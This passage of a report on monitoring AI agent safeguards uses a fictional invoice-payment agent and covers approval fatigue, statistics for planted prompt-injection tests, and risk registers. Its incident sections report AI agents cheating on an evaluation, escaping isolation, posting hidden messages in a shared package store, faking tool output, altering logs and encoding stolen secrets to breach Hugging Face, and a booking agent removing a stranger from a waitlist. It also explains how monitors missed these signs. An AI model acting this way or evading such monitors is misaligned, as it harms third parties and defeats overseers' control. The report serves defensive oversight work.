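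People may respond to the burden by switching approval off, so a control that had become less effective no longer covers those actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users ran about 20 per cent of sessions with full automatic approval, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many of them were still paying attention. A clerk can't supervise the invoice agent by interrupting it, because a run may be over in 18 seconds.

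The company should not judge its clerks by any one of these numbers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems, found no single behaviour that consistently showed good or poor oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Even a long streak of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 3 per cent of requests deserve rejection, a careful clerk will approve 50 in a row about one time in five.

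Reversed approvals are closer to what the company wants to know, but they arrive late. A supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment, so last week's approvals tend to look better than September's. The company should compare each month's approvals after the same interval, say 60 days, though this will still count only the errors that someone discovered.

More approval requests can also make approval worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. In the second system, the reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and clicks "approve" by habit, so in the paper's model safety is highest when the system sends only some actions for review. A filter that starts raising more false alarms can therefore weaken the clerks' checks without anyone changing the approval rule. Mitchell, Ghosh and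 Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills that reviewers need. They recommend rotating people through the job, as do Yu and colleagues, but neither group tested whether rotation helps.

### How many planted tests are enough?

A planted test is a harmless imitation of an attack, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a dummy account. The payment tool must be unable to send money to that account, and the log must label each test so Lind can leave it out of her daily counts. The filter and the clerk must not be able to see the label.

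A test measures different things depending on where the company inserts it. An attack fed straight into the filter tests only effectiveness, while one sent by e-mail also tests coverage. If the filter catches 42 of 44 attacks fed to it directly but only 30 of the same 44 sent by e-mail, something between the mailbox and the filter is probably removing or diverting the text.

A control can pass every test and still miss some attacks. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it blocks all of n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for m gives the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the miss rate, which is close to 3/n.

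| Tests, all blocked | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The dummy draft that the company sends every morning is thus good for detecting that a control has stopped altogether, but poor for detecting a partial loss. A filter whose recall has dropped to 85 per cent will still pass the test on most days.

To detect a fall in recall from p₀ to p₁, the company needs roughly this many tests:

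n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real fall in recall at 80 per cent. For a fall from 95 to 85 per cent, the bracket is (0.3585 + 0.3007) ÷ 0.10, or 6.59. Its square is 43.4, so the company needs 44 tests. This is approximate because misses come in whole numbers. An exact calculation requires 52 tests, with an alarm at six or more misses. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent takes about 150 tests to detect.

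These numbers apply only if the company already knows that recall was 95 per cent. If it has to estimate the old recall from a previous round of tests, it needs about 111 tests in each round to detect the same fall to 85 per cent.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the company writes 11 attacks and makes four versions of each by changing the supplier's name. In the worst case, all four versions of an attack pass or fail together, so 44 blocked tests provide only as much evidence as 11, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 24 per cent instead of 7.

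A filter can process 44 tests in minutes, but clerks who received 44 false invoices in one day would realize they were being tested. At one invoice a day, a round takes about nine weeks. The company may detect a large fall sooner if it feeds each result into the cumulative-sum test as it comes in.

### When the tests go stale

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful over time, because the people who maintain the filter adjust it until it passes every test, and attackers move on to other methods. Recall on the tests may then stay at 100 per cent for a year while recall on real attacks falls.

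Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends rerunning the original attacks alongside new ones and comparing the results with earlier rounds. It suggests doing this every quarter for high-risk agents and twice a year for others, with extra rounds after significant changes, but offers no evidence for those intervals. If a control failed at a random time between quarterly rounds, the next round would be about six weeks away on average.

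The set of old attacks stays the same, so if the filter scores lower on it than before, the filter or something around it has changed. A low score on the new attacks may only mean that they are harder. The company can check by testing an archived copy of the old filter against them. If both versions miss the same attacks, the filter hasn't deteriorated, but it no longer gives the protection that the threat assessment assumed.

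Keeping some attacks secret from whoever repairs the filter also helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this when it tested Claude Code's classifier. It shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and then tested the new version on a second set it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks in the second set that the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. It also missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

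That small loss is a reason to keep the old tests even after every version of the filter passes them, since a repair can reopen a gap the invoice company thought it had closed. Old tests take little effort to run on a filter, so the company could repeat them every week and after every update, and write new attacks only for the quarterly round.

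## What did the signals look like in real incidents?

Planted tests can show the company whether a control works, but not how its staff will respond to a real alarm. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, there were signs of trouble before anyone stopped it. Two began with stolen keys. In the third, AI agents broke into a company's systems without anyone telling them to, and in the fourth, an agent harmed a stranger while doing its user a favour.

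### Stolen keys to a chat agent

Drift, from the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing. It connects to a customer's other systems, such as the sales database Salesforce, through OAuth tokens, which are keys that let one program use another without a password. According to the law firm McDermott's client note, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. In August the attackers used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reported that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

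*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google advisory, describes the traces the thieves left. They first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each database, and then exported data in bulk. A chat agent has little need to count every record. Some requests came from a program calling itself "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", an odd name for software that should work for one customer at a time. Other requests used the standard names of common Python tools, which many harmless scripts also use. Eighteen of the 20 network addresses that Google listed belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The thieves deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained.

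The advisory does not identify who noticed first. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known use. On 28 August, Google confirmed that 19 days earlier the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a very small number of accounts.

Salesloft had failed to protect the tokens, and the affected databases accepted them even from Tor. If a customer had accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's servers, the thieves would also have needed access to those servers.

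### An AI tool as the way into Vercel

Vercel hosts websites for other companies. In 2026 an attacker got into its systems through Context.ai, an AI tool one of its employees used. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker moved from Context.ai to the employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and finally to customers' environment variables. These are settings a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys.

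Most of the dates come from security companies. Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026) reports that a Context.ai employee downloaded cheating scripts for Roblox in February and infected a computer with password-stealing software. In March Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems and blocked the access, but it did not realise the intruder had also taken OAuth tokens. Trend Micro dates the takeover of the Vercel employee's Google account to March, and the first listing of customers' variables to March or April. Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April.

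One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had told them about a leaked key on 10 April, which may have been a warning from outside Vercel. Trend Micro has only a single source for this, and the key could have leaked some other way. When Vercel searched its logs more widely, it found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the incident.

The same search turned up a small number of additional victims. Vercel had re-examined its logs of network requests and environment variable reads, so the evidence was already there. A single read is probably routine, but one employee's account reading the variables of many customers would be a much better signal. Vercel does not say what raised the alarm, who noticed it or when.

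Two controls were inadequate. Context.ai shut out the intruder but did not revoke the stolen tokens. At Vercel, anyone with enough access could decrypt any variable that the customer had not marked "sensitive". Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

Drift and Context.ai held keys to other systems, which made them useful to the attackers, and most of the traces were in those systems' logs. If someone stole the invoice agent's mailbox key and used another program to read every supplier's e-mail, Lind could find nothing wrong in any of the agent's runs. She would need the mailbox provider's access log to see the other program's activity.

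### OpenAI's three weekend alerts

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but they shared a store of software packages. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the signs that were visible.

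| Date | What was visible | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package store | Found it only in the later investigation |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file | Found it only in the later investigation |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using such notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
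| 27 June | Alert: agents are scanning the internal network | Traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the store stops working; staff find unauthorised administrator access | Rebuilt the store; resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Alert: unusual calls to identity services | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

The staff who handled the June alert had established that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network, but they advised that the test did not have to stop. One likely reason is that the agents' task was to attack software, so signs of an attack looked normal. The alert was correct, but the staff had no baseline for telling permitted hacking from unauthorized hacking.

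After the July outage, OpenAI removed the credential that the agents had shared and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Agents reached the internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online. They also started a new message board, writing messages in folder names instead of files. A monitor that searched files for messages would have missed the new board, but a count of everything the agents wrote to the store would have revealed both boards, because the agents needed the store only to fetch packages.

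More than 50 agents posted on the new board within a few hours of the first message. About 1,200 used it between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research.

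The agents also experimented with hiding what they did. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent deliberately made a tool return false output, though these were obvious tests. Agents changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators found no successful edits to the originals from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. Without those originals, the investigation would have been much harder.

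The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI did detect the activity on its own systems, but Hugging Face had stopped the break-in on its side about six days before the alert.

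OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning, but mainly for coding agents and much less for research runs like these. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is optimistic because OpenAI now knows what such an attack looks like. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody acted decisively. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

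All three alerts came on weekends. The invoice agent would do about 26,000 runs between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, so Lind's company has to decide who can pause it during that time.

### Hugging Face's side of the break-in

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents were inside for roughly two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The security team cut off the agents' access on Monday.

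Accounts differ on how well detection worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that connected several signals. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later, more detailed company report. According to that summary, several security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them during the attack because the alerts were given too low a priority. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* interprets the same report as showing a failure to get human attention, and adds that the defences had blocked repeated attempts for several days without anyone following up. These accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals but ranked the result too low to alert anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within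 minutes on any day of the week.

Some evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded the data they took. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. If the invoice company planted the fictional supplier's account number in its records, the same kind of encoding would hide that number from a search.

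Hugging Face also could not use commercial AI models, its first choice, to analyze the attack logs, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an openly available model on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours, work that it says would usually take days. Lind's company should check in advance that the model it plans to use will process a log full of injected instructions.

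### A gym booking with no attacker

The Australian Signals Directorate took its account of the gym-booking agent from an ABC News report. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) adds that the user, who was fourth on a waiting list, had asked the agent to move him up. The agent removed the person at the top and told the user it had done this to test whether the system would allow it.

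The user was the first to notice, because the agent told him, apparently in the same conversation. Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reports that he warned the gym when the agent could not undo the removal. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates* quotes his blog: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." A monitor looking for hostile instructions would have found none.

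The booking system lacked a basic control. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the system never checked whether a booking belonged to the person cancelling it. The gym could have looked for cancellations from accounts that had not made the booking, excluding those by reception staff. The user's agent also needed no approval for an action that affected someone else.

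The evidence for this case is thin because the public accounts depend on the user and his agent's messages, without records from the gym, and he has since deleted the blog post. If the story is accurate, he learned of the harm only because the agent reported it honestly. A company should not depend on agents to do this, since OpenAI's agents practised faking tool output.

### How long the signals went unanswered

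The table separates OpenAI from Hugging Face because each had its own records and its own alarms.

| Organisation | Earliest available signal | Signal that raised the alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's customers | 8 August 2025: record counts and bulk exports under Drift's token | Not published; Salesloft and Salesforce revoked tokens on 20 August | 12 days until the tokens were revoked |
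| Vercel | March 2026: an outsider in an employee's Google account | Not published; Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April | About 3 to 7 weeks until disclosure |
| OpenAI | 20 April 2026: an unexpected file in the package store | 19 July: unusual calls to identity services | 90 days; 22 days from the June alert |
| Hugging Face | By 11 July 2026: blocked attempts, then a first confirmed leak | Several connected signals; access cut on 13 July | About two and a half days from the leak |
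| Gym | A customer's place cancelled from someone else's account | The agent's own message to its user | Not published; apparently very short |

For Drift's customers and Vercel, the delay can be measured only up to the first published response, so someone may have noticed sooner than the table shows.

Early responses often left part of the problem in place. Context.ai blocked the intruder but missed the stolen tokens. Google revoked Drift's e-mail tokens only after a further finding, and OpenAI repaired the package store but put agents back on the same kind of test. The invoice company would make the same mistake with run 7310 if it held the payment but left the false note in the agent's memory. Before Lind closes an alarm, she should check everything the attacker could have changed or copied, including keys and notes.

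### What the published cases leave out

Four incidents cannot show how common each kind of signal is. Companies have more reason to publish when customers or another victim already know that something happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically.

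The published delays also over-represent detected attacks. If someone has been taking 900 euros a week from a company since 2025 and nobody has noticed, there is no delay to record. Typical delays are therefore probably longer than the published ones.

The sources have limits too. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit, so the history of the alerts comes mainly from OpenAI. The investigators also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. Comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quote METR's example of the risk, in which a model failed to describe a malicious and deceptive action clearly, making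 its account substantially misleading.

Hindsight makes the early signals look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) correctly calls the June alert a warning sign, but judging whether the staff should have recognised it requires knowing how many similar alerts had come from harmless tests. Letting the test continue is much harder to defend if there were two such alerts that month than if there were 200, because stopping the test for each of 200 alerts would have disrupted a lot of work.

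The invoice company can collect this information about its own alarms. For each one that Lind dismisses, she can record what she knew, which innocent explanation she accepted and how she checked it. If a dismissed alarm turns out months later to have come from an attack, the company can compare it with all the similar ones she was right to dismiss.

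## What do a named owner and a target date add to monitoring?

Monitoring can reveal a weakness that then stays open for weeks. At OpenAI, agents were still using the package store as a message board in July 2026, weeks after staff first noticed the practice. A risk register should shorten such delays by giving each weakness an owner and a target date. If the company also connects the register to its monitoring, it knows whom to alert when an alarm goes off and how long it has to watch more closely than usual.

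### Reduce, avoid, transfer or accept

The payment tool can't stop a false payment if an attacker has already persuaded a clerk to add the account to the supplier file. The company has four ways to treat this risk, and each needs different monitoring.

| Choice | In the invoice agent | What to monitor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce | Phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before adding an account | Share of new accounts with a recorded call before the first payment |
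| Avoid | Let only people pay new accounts | The agent's payments to new accounts, which should be zero |
| Transfer | Insure against payment fraud | Whether the policy covers payments by an AI agent, and whether the company meets its conditions |
| Accept | Leave things as they are, up to a stated loss and date | Attempts and losses, compared with the amount accepted |

Companies often combine these choices. In Lind's row, the phone call reduces the risk and the company accepts the rest. Transfer is easy to overrate, because an insurer may refund 900 euros but the company still has to find the false account and pay the real supplier.

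### Who accepts, who repairs, who operates and who answers

A column headed "owner" can hide four different jobs.

| Job | In the invoice company | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the risk | Finance director | Decides how much loss the company will tolerate, and until when |
| Owning the treatment | Marta Lind | Gets the phone call into routine use by 31 January |
| Operating the control | Clerks in accounts payable | Make the calls and record them |
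| Receiving the alarm | Lind in office hours, a duty manager otherwise | Decides what to do about a particular payment |

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, uses "risk owner" for the first of these jobs. According to High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*, a consultancy's guide that quotes the clause, risk owners must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. Lind is in the register because she is answerable for the work. An auditor who mistook her for the risk owner would conclude that she, as head of accounts payable, had accepted the loss, which she may have no authority to do.

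Control CA-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires a senior "authorizing official" in US federal agencies to accept the risk explicitly. This official also oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. That is sensible, because someone who accepts a delay should be able to pay to end it.

Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* has one field for the agent's owner or sponsor but separate signature fields for the owner, security, privacy, legal and management. It has a review date for the whole assessment but no completion dates for individual unfinished measures, so a company using it would have to add them.

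In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs. The riskiest combination is owning a treatment and also deciding when it is finished. NIST's independent assessors may not assess their own work, but keeping those roles separate takes staff. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the independent group could assess only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorisation in a year, according to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen carried out for the VA's Office of Inspector General.

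### What ISO/IEC 27001 and the US federal plan ask for

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 27001 requires an organisation to compare its chosen controls with the reference list in Annex A, to avoid overlooking a necessary one. It then records which controls it needs, whether they are in place and why it left others out. It also writes a treatment plan, gets the risk owners' approval and keeps records of the process. Clause 8.3 covers carrying out the plan, and the auditor Barker notes in *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 8.3 Information Security Risk Treatment Explained* that the organisation needs evidence of this. Neither clause sets a deadline for a repair.

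The American counterpart is the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which control CA-5 requires. It documents how an organisation intends to correct the weaknesses it has found. The organisation must update the plan using assessments, audits and continuous monitoring, but NIST lets it choose how often. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, requires an update at least monthly, according to Cloudaware's *CA-5 Plan of Action and Milestones (L)(M)(H)*, while Tarleton State University's *CA-5* requires one every other year. A repair at the university could fall due and be completed 45 days late between two updates.

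CA-5 doesn't prescribe the plan's columns either. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has filled in the details, which its inspector general describes in *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026). Staff assign responsible people, rate the weakness, estimate the cost, and set milestones and a completion date. Before closing an item, they must provide evidence that the work corrected the weakness. Reviewers check closed items every month and reopen those with too little evidence.

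NIST connects such plans to monitoring in another control, CA-7(4), which separates compliance from effectiveness. For Lind's treatment, compliance means that clerks make the phone calls, and effectiveness means that the calls stop false accounts. A clerk who calls the number printed in the attacker's email has complied, but the call doesn't stop the false account.

### Connecting the register to the alarms

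**An open treatment gets a temporary signal and a lower threshold for responding.** While a gap is open, the same odd event is more likely to be a successful attack, so weaker evidence justifies a response. Until 31 January, a program could list each day's first payments to newly added accounts and mark any account that another supplier already uses or that is in a different country from the supplier. Both can have innocent explanations, such as a shared parent company or a foreign bank. Lind might normally review these cases monthly, but while the gap is open she checks each one before the payment goes out.

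Her treatment also includes daily updates of the supplier file. Until those updates run reliably, the company can lower the limit *h* in its cumulative-sum test on held drafts from 5 to 4. On average, the test then detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after 8.4 days instead of 10.4, but it gives a false alarm every 168 days instead of every 465. The company restores the old limit when the treatment closes.

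*For AI Developers*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), similarly pairs risks with measures. Its example is a fact-checking agent with three residual risks, including sophisticated prompt injection. For that risk, the team monitors the agent's calls and outputs for anomalies. The team will review the risks and measures "periodically", but the example gives no name or date, so it is unclear who would notice if the monitoring lapsed.

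**An alarm goes to the owner of the matching risk.** Each detector's alarms should carry the row number of that risk in the register. An account mismatch goes to Lind, while a payment call that matches no run goes to whoever owns the risk of stolen keys. An alarm with no matching row goes to the duty manager and means that the register is missing a risk.

At some medical and data centres covered by the VA audit, several VA organisations shared a network, and nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring and repairing certain devices. The auditors blamed this unclear ownership for significant vulnerabilities in components outside the central IT office's control.

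The owner usually knows the common innocent explanations for an alarm best. But Lind has a reason to prefer them, since a true alarm may reflect badly on her unfinished work. A second person should therefore see the alarms she dismisses. Outside office hours, the duty manager needs the authority to pause payments.

**A missed target date can trigger an alert.** A program can compare target dates with the register every morning. It could remind Lind on 17 January, while there is still time to get help, and alert both her and the finance director on 1 February if the treatment is still open. If it is still open a week later, the finance director has to pay for more help, stop the agent from paying new accounts, or accept the longer exposure in writing.

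This alarm requires no statistics, and its only common false alarm is a finished treatment that nobody marked as finished. But Lind could easily defeat the alarm by changing the date, so the finance director should approve each extension. The register should also keep the original date beside the new one, so that a treatment postponed five times doesn't appear to be on schedule.

**A treatment closes only when its signal shows that the control works.** Suppose the payment tool now refuses to pay any new account without a recorded call. By 31 January the company can plant 59 draft payments to such accounts and check that the tool blocks them all. If it does, the company can rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence.

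Those tests don't show whether the clerks make the calls they record. To check that, the company needs to plant requests for account changes over several weeks, and perhaps compare the call records with the phone bill. Until the results are in, the row should read "in place, under observation" and keep its temporary signal.

### What 45 days of delay would cost

The register's dates become more useful when the company puts a price on them. The basic sum is:

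expected successes = attempts per day × success rate × days open

Suppose attackers make 2 attempts a day and each has a 5 per cent chance of success. If the gap is open for the 30 days from 1 to 31 January, the company should expect 2 × 0.05 × 30 = 3 successful attacks, with about a 95 per cent chance of at least one. If Lind's treatment slips by 45 days, to 17 March, the expected number rises by 2 × 0.05 × 45 = 4.5, to 7.5.

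Until the treatment is in place, a second clerk has to compare any payment to a newly added account, whatever the amount, with the supplier's earlier invoices before approving it. If this catches half of the false payments, the success rate falls to 2.5 per cent. The table assumes a loss of 900 euros per success.

| Course of events | First 30 days | 45-day slip | Total | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
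| On time, no temporary rule | 3 | – | 3 | 2,700 euros |
| On time, rule from the start | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1,350 euros |
| Late, no temporary rule | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6,750 euros |
| Late, rule only once the date has passed | 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 4,725 euros |
| Late, rule from the start | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3,375 euros |

Finishing late with the rule in force throughout leads to more expected successes than finishing on time without the rule. The rule prevents 45 euros of fraud a day and each check costs 2 euros, so it is worthwhile only if it sends fewer than about 22 payments a day to a clerk. With 15 such payments, it costs 30 euros a day. Requiring approval for all of the day's roughly 9,800 payments would cost about 19,600 euros to prevent the same fraud.

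The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. Over the 75 days, there would be 1.5 successes at 1 per cent and 15 at 10 per cent. The loss per success is probably too low, because a false account in the supplier file can receive several payments before the real supplier complains. An attacker who succeeds once will also be tempted to try again. The estimate is most useful for comparing open treatments, so Lind should address a delay that costs 90 euros a day before one that costs 5.

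### An expiry date for accepted risks

An accepted risk has no target date because there is no repair to schedule, so it can stay in the register for years without anyone looking at it again. If the acceptance has an expiry date, the person who accepted the risk must renew the decision or withdraw it.

Suppose the phone calls cut the success rate to 1 per cent and the company accepts the remaining risk. At two attempts a day, it is accepting about 7.3 successes a year, costing 6,570 euros. The finance director could sign for that amount until 30 June 2027. If attempts rise to six a day before then, the annual loss triples to about 19,700 euros, far more than the director agreed to accept. Whoever renews the acceptance should therefore start from the attempts and losses of the past six months, not from last year's form.

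The company also has to decide what happens if nobody renews the acceptance. If it continues anyway, the expiry date is only a reminder. It would be safer for the harness to have a clerk review every payment to a newly added account from 1 July until the finance director signs again. This would inconvenience enough people that somebody would probably ask for a decision.

USDA uses a separate form to accept a risk and record whether the decision depends on compensating controls, the substitute safeguards an organisation uses when it can't repair the weakness itself. This record matters when the acceptance comes up for renewal, because those safeguards may have weakened. Overdue repairs need to be documented just as formally. TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax service, told the service to have a plan of action, a risk-based decision or both for overdue configuration weaknesses. With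 neither, the tax service would in effect be accepting the risk without anyone having signed for it.

### How often organisations miss their dates

Recent American audits describe many missed dates. The USDA inspection covered records from October 2023 to May 2025 and found that agencies hadn't recorded required information such as completion dates and milestones. The chief information officer's staff had not ensured that agencies repaired weaknesses promptly. The staff cited a lack of resources, but USDA OIG objected that they had no alternative measures in the meantime. Temporary approval rules are one such measure. The published inspection report withholds the figures for security reasons.

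Three systems at the US government's personnel agency (OPM) had weaknesses in the encryption of data in transit, and the planned completion dates for the fixes had passed without being updated, according to OPM OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025). One of the items had been open since fiscal year 2022. OPM's own tests had also found more than 740 controls that 35 systems met only partly or not at all, but it had only 208 open plans. One plan can cover several controls, so the difference is not a count of missing plans. OPM agreed to the recommendation to document all such risks, but said it now tracks only significant findings, to save paperwork.

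*IRS Security Lapses Could Put Tax Data At Risk, TIGTA Says* (Farrell, 2025) reports that the IRS missed deadlines for resolving vulnerabilities. *Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking* (Doyle, 2025) reports that inspectors at the Interior Department found a "high number of unresolved critical and high impact vulnerabilities" despite earlier warnings. Seventeen of the 19 recommendations in the VA audit continued from the year before, some in modified form.

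These audits show that repairs can run past their target dates even where rules require a plan, but they don't give an overall share of late repairs. Inspectors also look for failures, which are common in large departments with old equipment. The audits don't compare organisations that set dates with those that don't, so they can't show that setting a date makes repairs faster.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary IT and may not carry over to agents. A missing software patch usually has a known remedy, and a scanner can confirm that the patch is installed. Prompt injection has no patch, so it's harder to define when the work is finished. On the other hand, the invoice company can remove one of its agent's permissions in minutes, while a hospital may wait years to replace an old medical scanner. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that governance mechanisms for people don't always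 work for autonomous agents. But a named owner is still a person and can forget a date for any kind of system.

### Closing a treatment too early

A target date may encourage Lind to mark the treatment as done before it is complete. On 30 January she could point to a written procedure and a training session as evidence that it was finished, and so avoid an awkward conversation with the finance director. The temporary approval rule would then end while the gap was still open. It would be better for the company if she admitted that she had missed the date.

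The VA and its auditors disagreed about whether some actions were done. The department rejected the auditors' recommendations and said that many of the actions were already under way or implemented. The auditors replied that several of the measures it cited had not been in place during the audit, and that they couldn't evaluate future capabilities. Some of the disagreement was about what the rules required, so this isn't simply a case of false closure.

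Auditors record promised fixes separately from completed ones. In its audit of the Environmental Protection Agency, EPA OIG (2026) listed one recommendation as completed and the others as "resolved with corrective actions pending", with estimated dates. NRC OIG, which audits the US nuclear regulator, records a target date but closes a recommendation only after confirming the evidence.

The invoice company can do the same if someone other than Lind closes the row. It should also treat an honest extension as less serious than a closure it later has to reverse. Written rules alone won't ensure this. USDA's procedures for evidence and monthly reviews date from 2021, but its agencies were still leaving out basic dates years later. Software that blocks anyone from closing a row without test results would be harder to ignore than a written rule.

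### When only the supplier can repair the model

Suppose a new version of the model follows hidden instructions more often than the old one, and only the supplier can retrain it. A row that reads "Fix the model; owner: Marta Lind; 31 March" would make Lind answerable for something she can't do.

The row should instead list work the company can do. By 31 March, Lind could obtain a written repair date from the supplier or move the agent to another model. In the meantime, the harness could strip hidden text from invoices and send the doubtful ones to a clerk. If Lind misses the date and lacks the authority to change supplier, the matter goes to the finance director, who can approve the change.

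US guidance extends the plan of action to suppliers. myctrl.tools' *CA-5 Plan Of Action And Milestones* reproduces a requirement for a separate supply-chain plan with tasks, resources, milestones and completion dates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the agency obtain forms in which its software producers attest to secure development, and request a plan of action if it could not get them.

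Such requests carry more weight if the contract provides for them. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found gaps in the department's contracts in *Deficiencies With Incorporating Required Cybersecurity Language in HHS Contracts* (2025). A recommendation to confirm that IT service contracts include the required language on incident reporting was still open at the last update, in August 2026, according to the agency's *Recommendations Tracker*. The next update is due in February 2027.

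If a large government department has trouble getting its contract terms right, one invoice company is unlikely to dictate terms to a major model supplier. But the company can still decide what the model may do with the company's money. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so the date in that row should be the deadline for limiting the damage, followed by a date when acceptance of the remaining risk expires.

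## Which changes should force a fresh threat assessment?

Lind's row in the risk register calls for a new assessment if the agent gains a tool or a new source of text, or if a payment reaches an account that isn't in the supplier file. These triggers would force a review if someone gave the agent a calculator, but not if the AI supplier replaced the model. The company needs a test that also covers changes nobody anticipated when writing the register.

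A simple rule is to reassess whenever a change could make an assumption of the last assessment false. The size of the change is a poor guide. Raising the approval limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros alters one number, but it lets the agent make much larger payments without a clerk's approval. Moving the invoice archive to another data centre is a big project, but every assumption may still hold if the agent never reads the archive.

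The word "could" keeps the test quick, because whoever applies it only has to find an assumption that is in doubt. The reassessment then establishes whether that assumption is still true. The test requires a written list of assumptions. If a change worries people but affects nothing on the list, the list is probably missing an assumption.

A partial reassessment covers only the rows of the register that depend on the doubtful assumption. A full reassessment starts over, identifying who could attack, how, and with what effect. The company needs a full one when a change gives outsiders a new way in, gives the agent something new to leak or damage, or removes a barrier that many rows rely on, because the old list of threats may then be incomplete.

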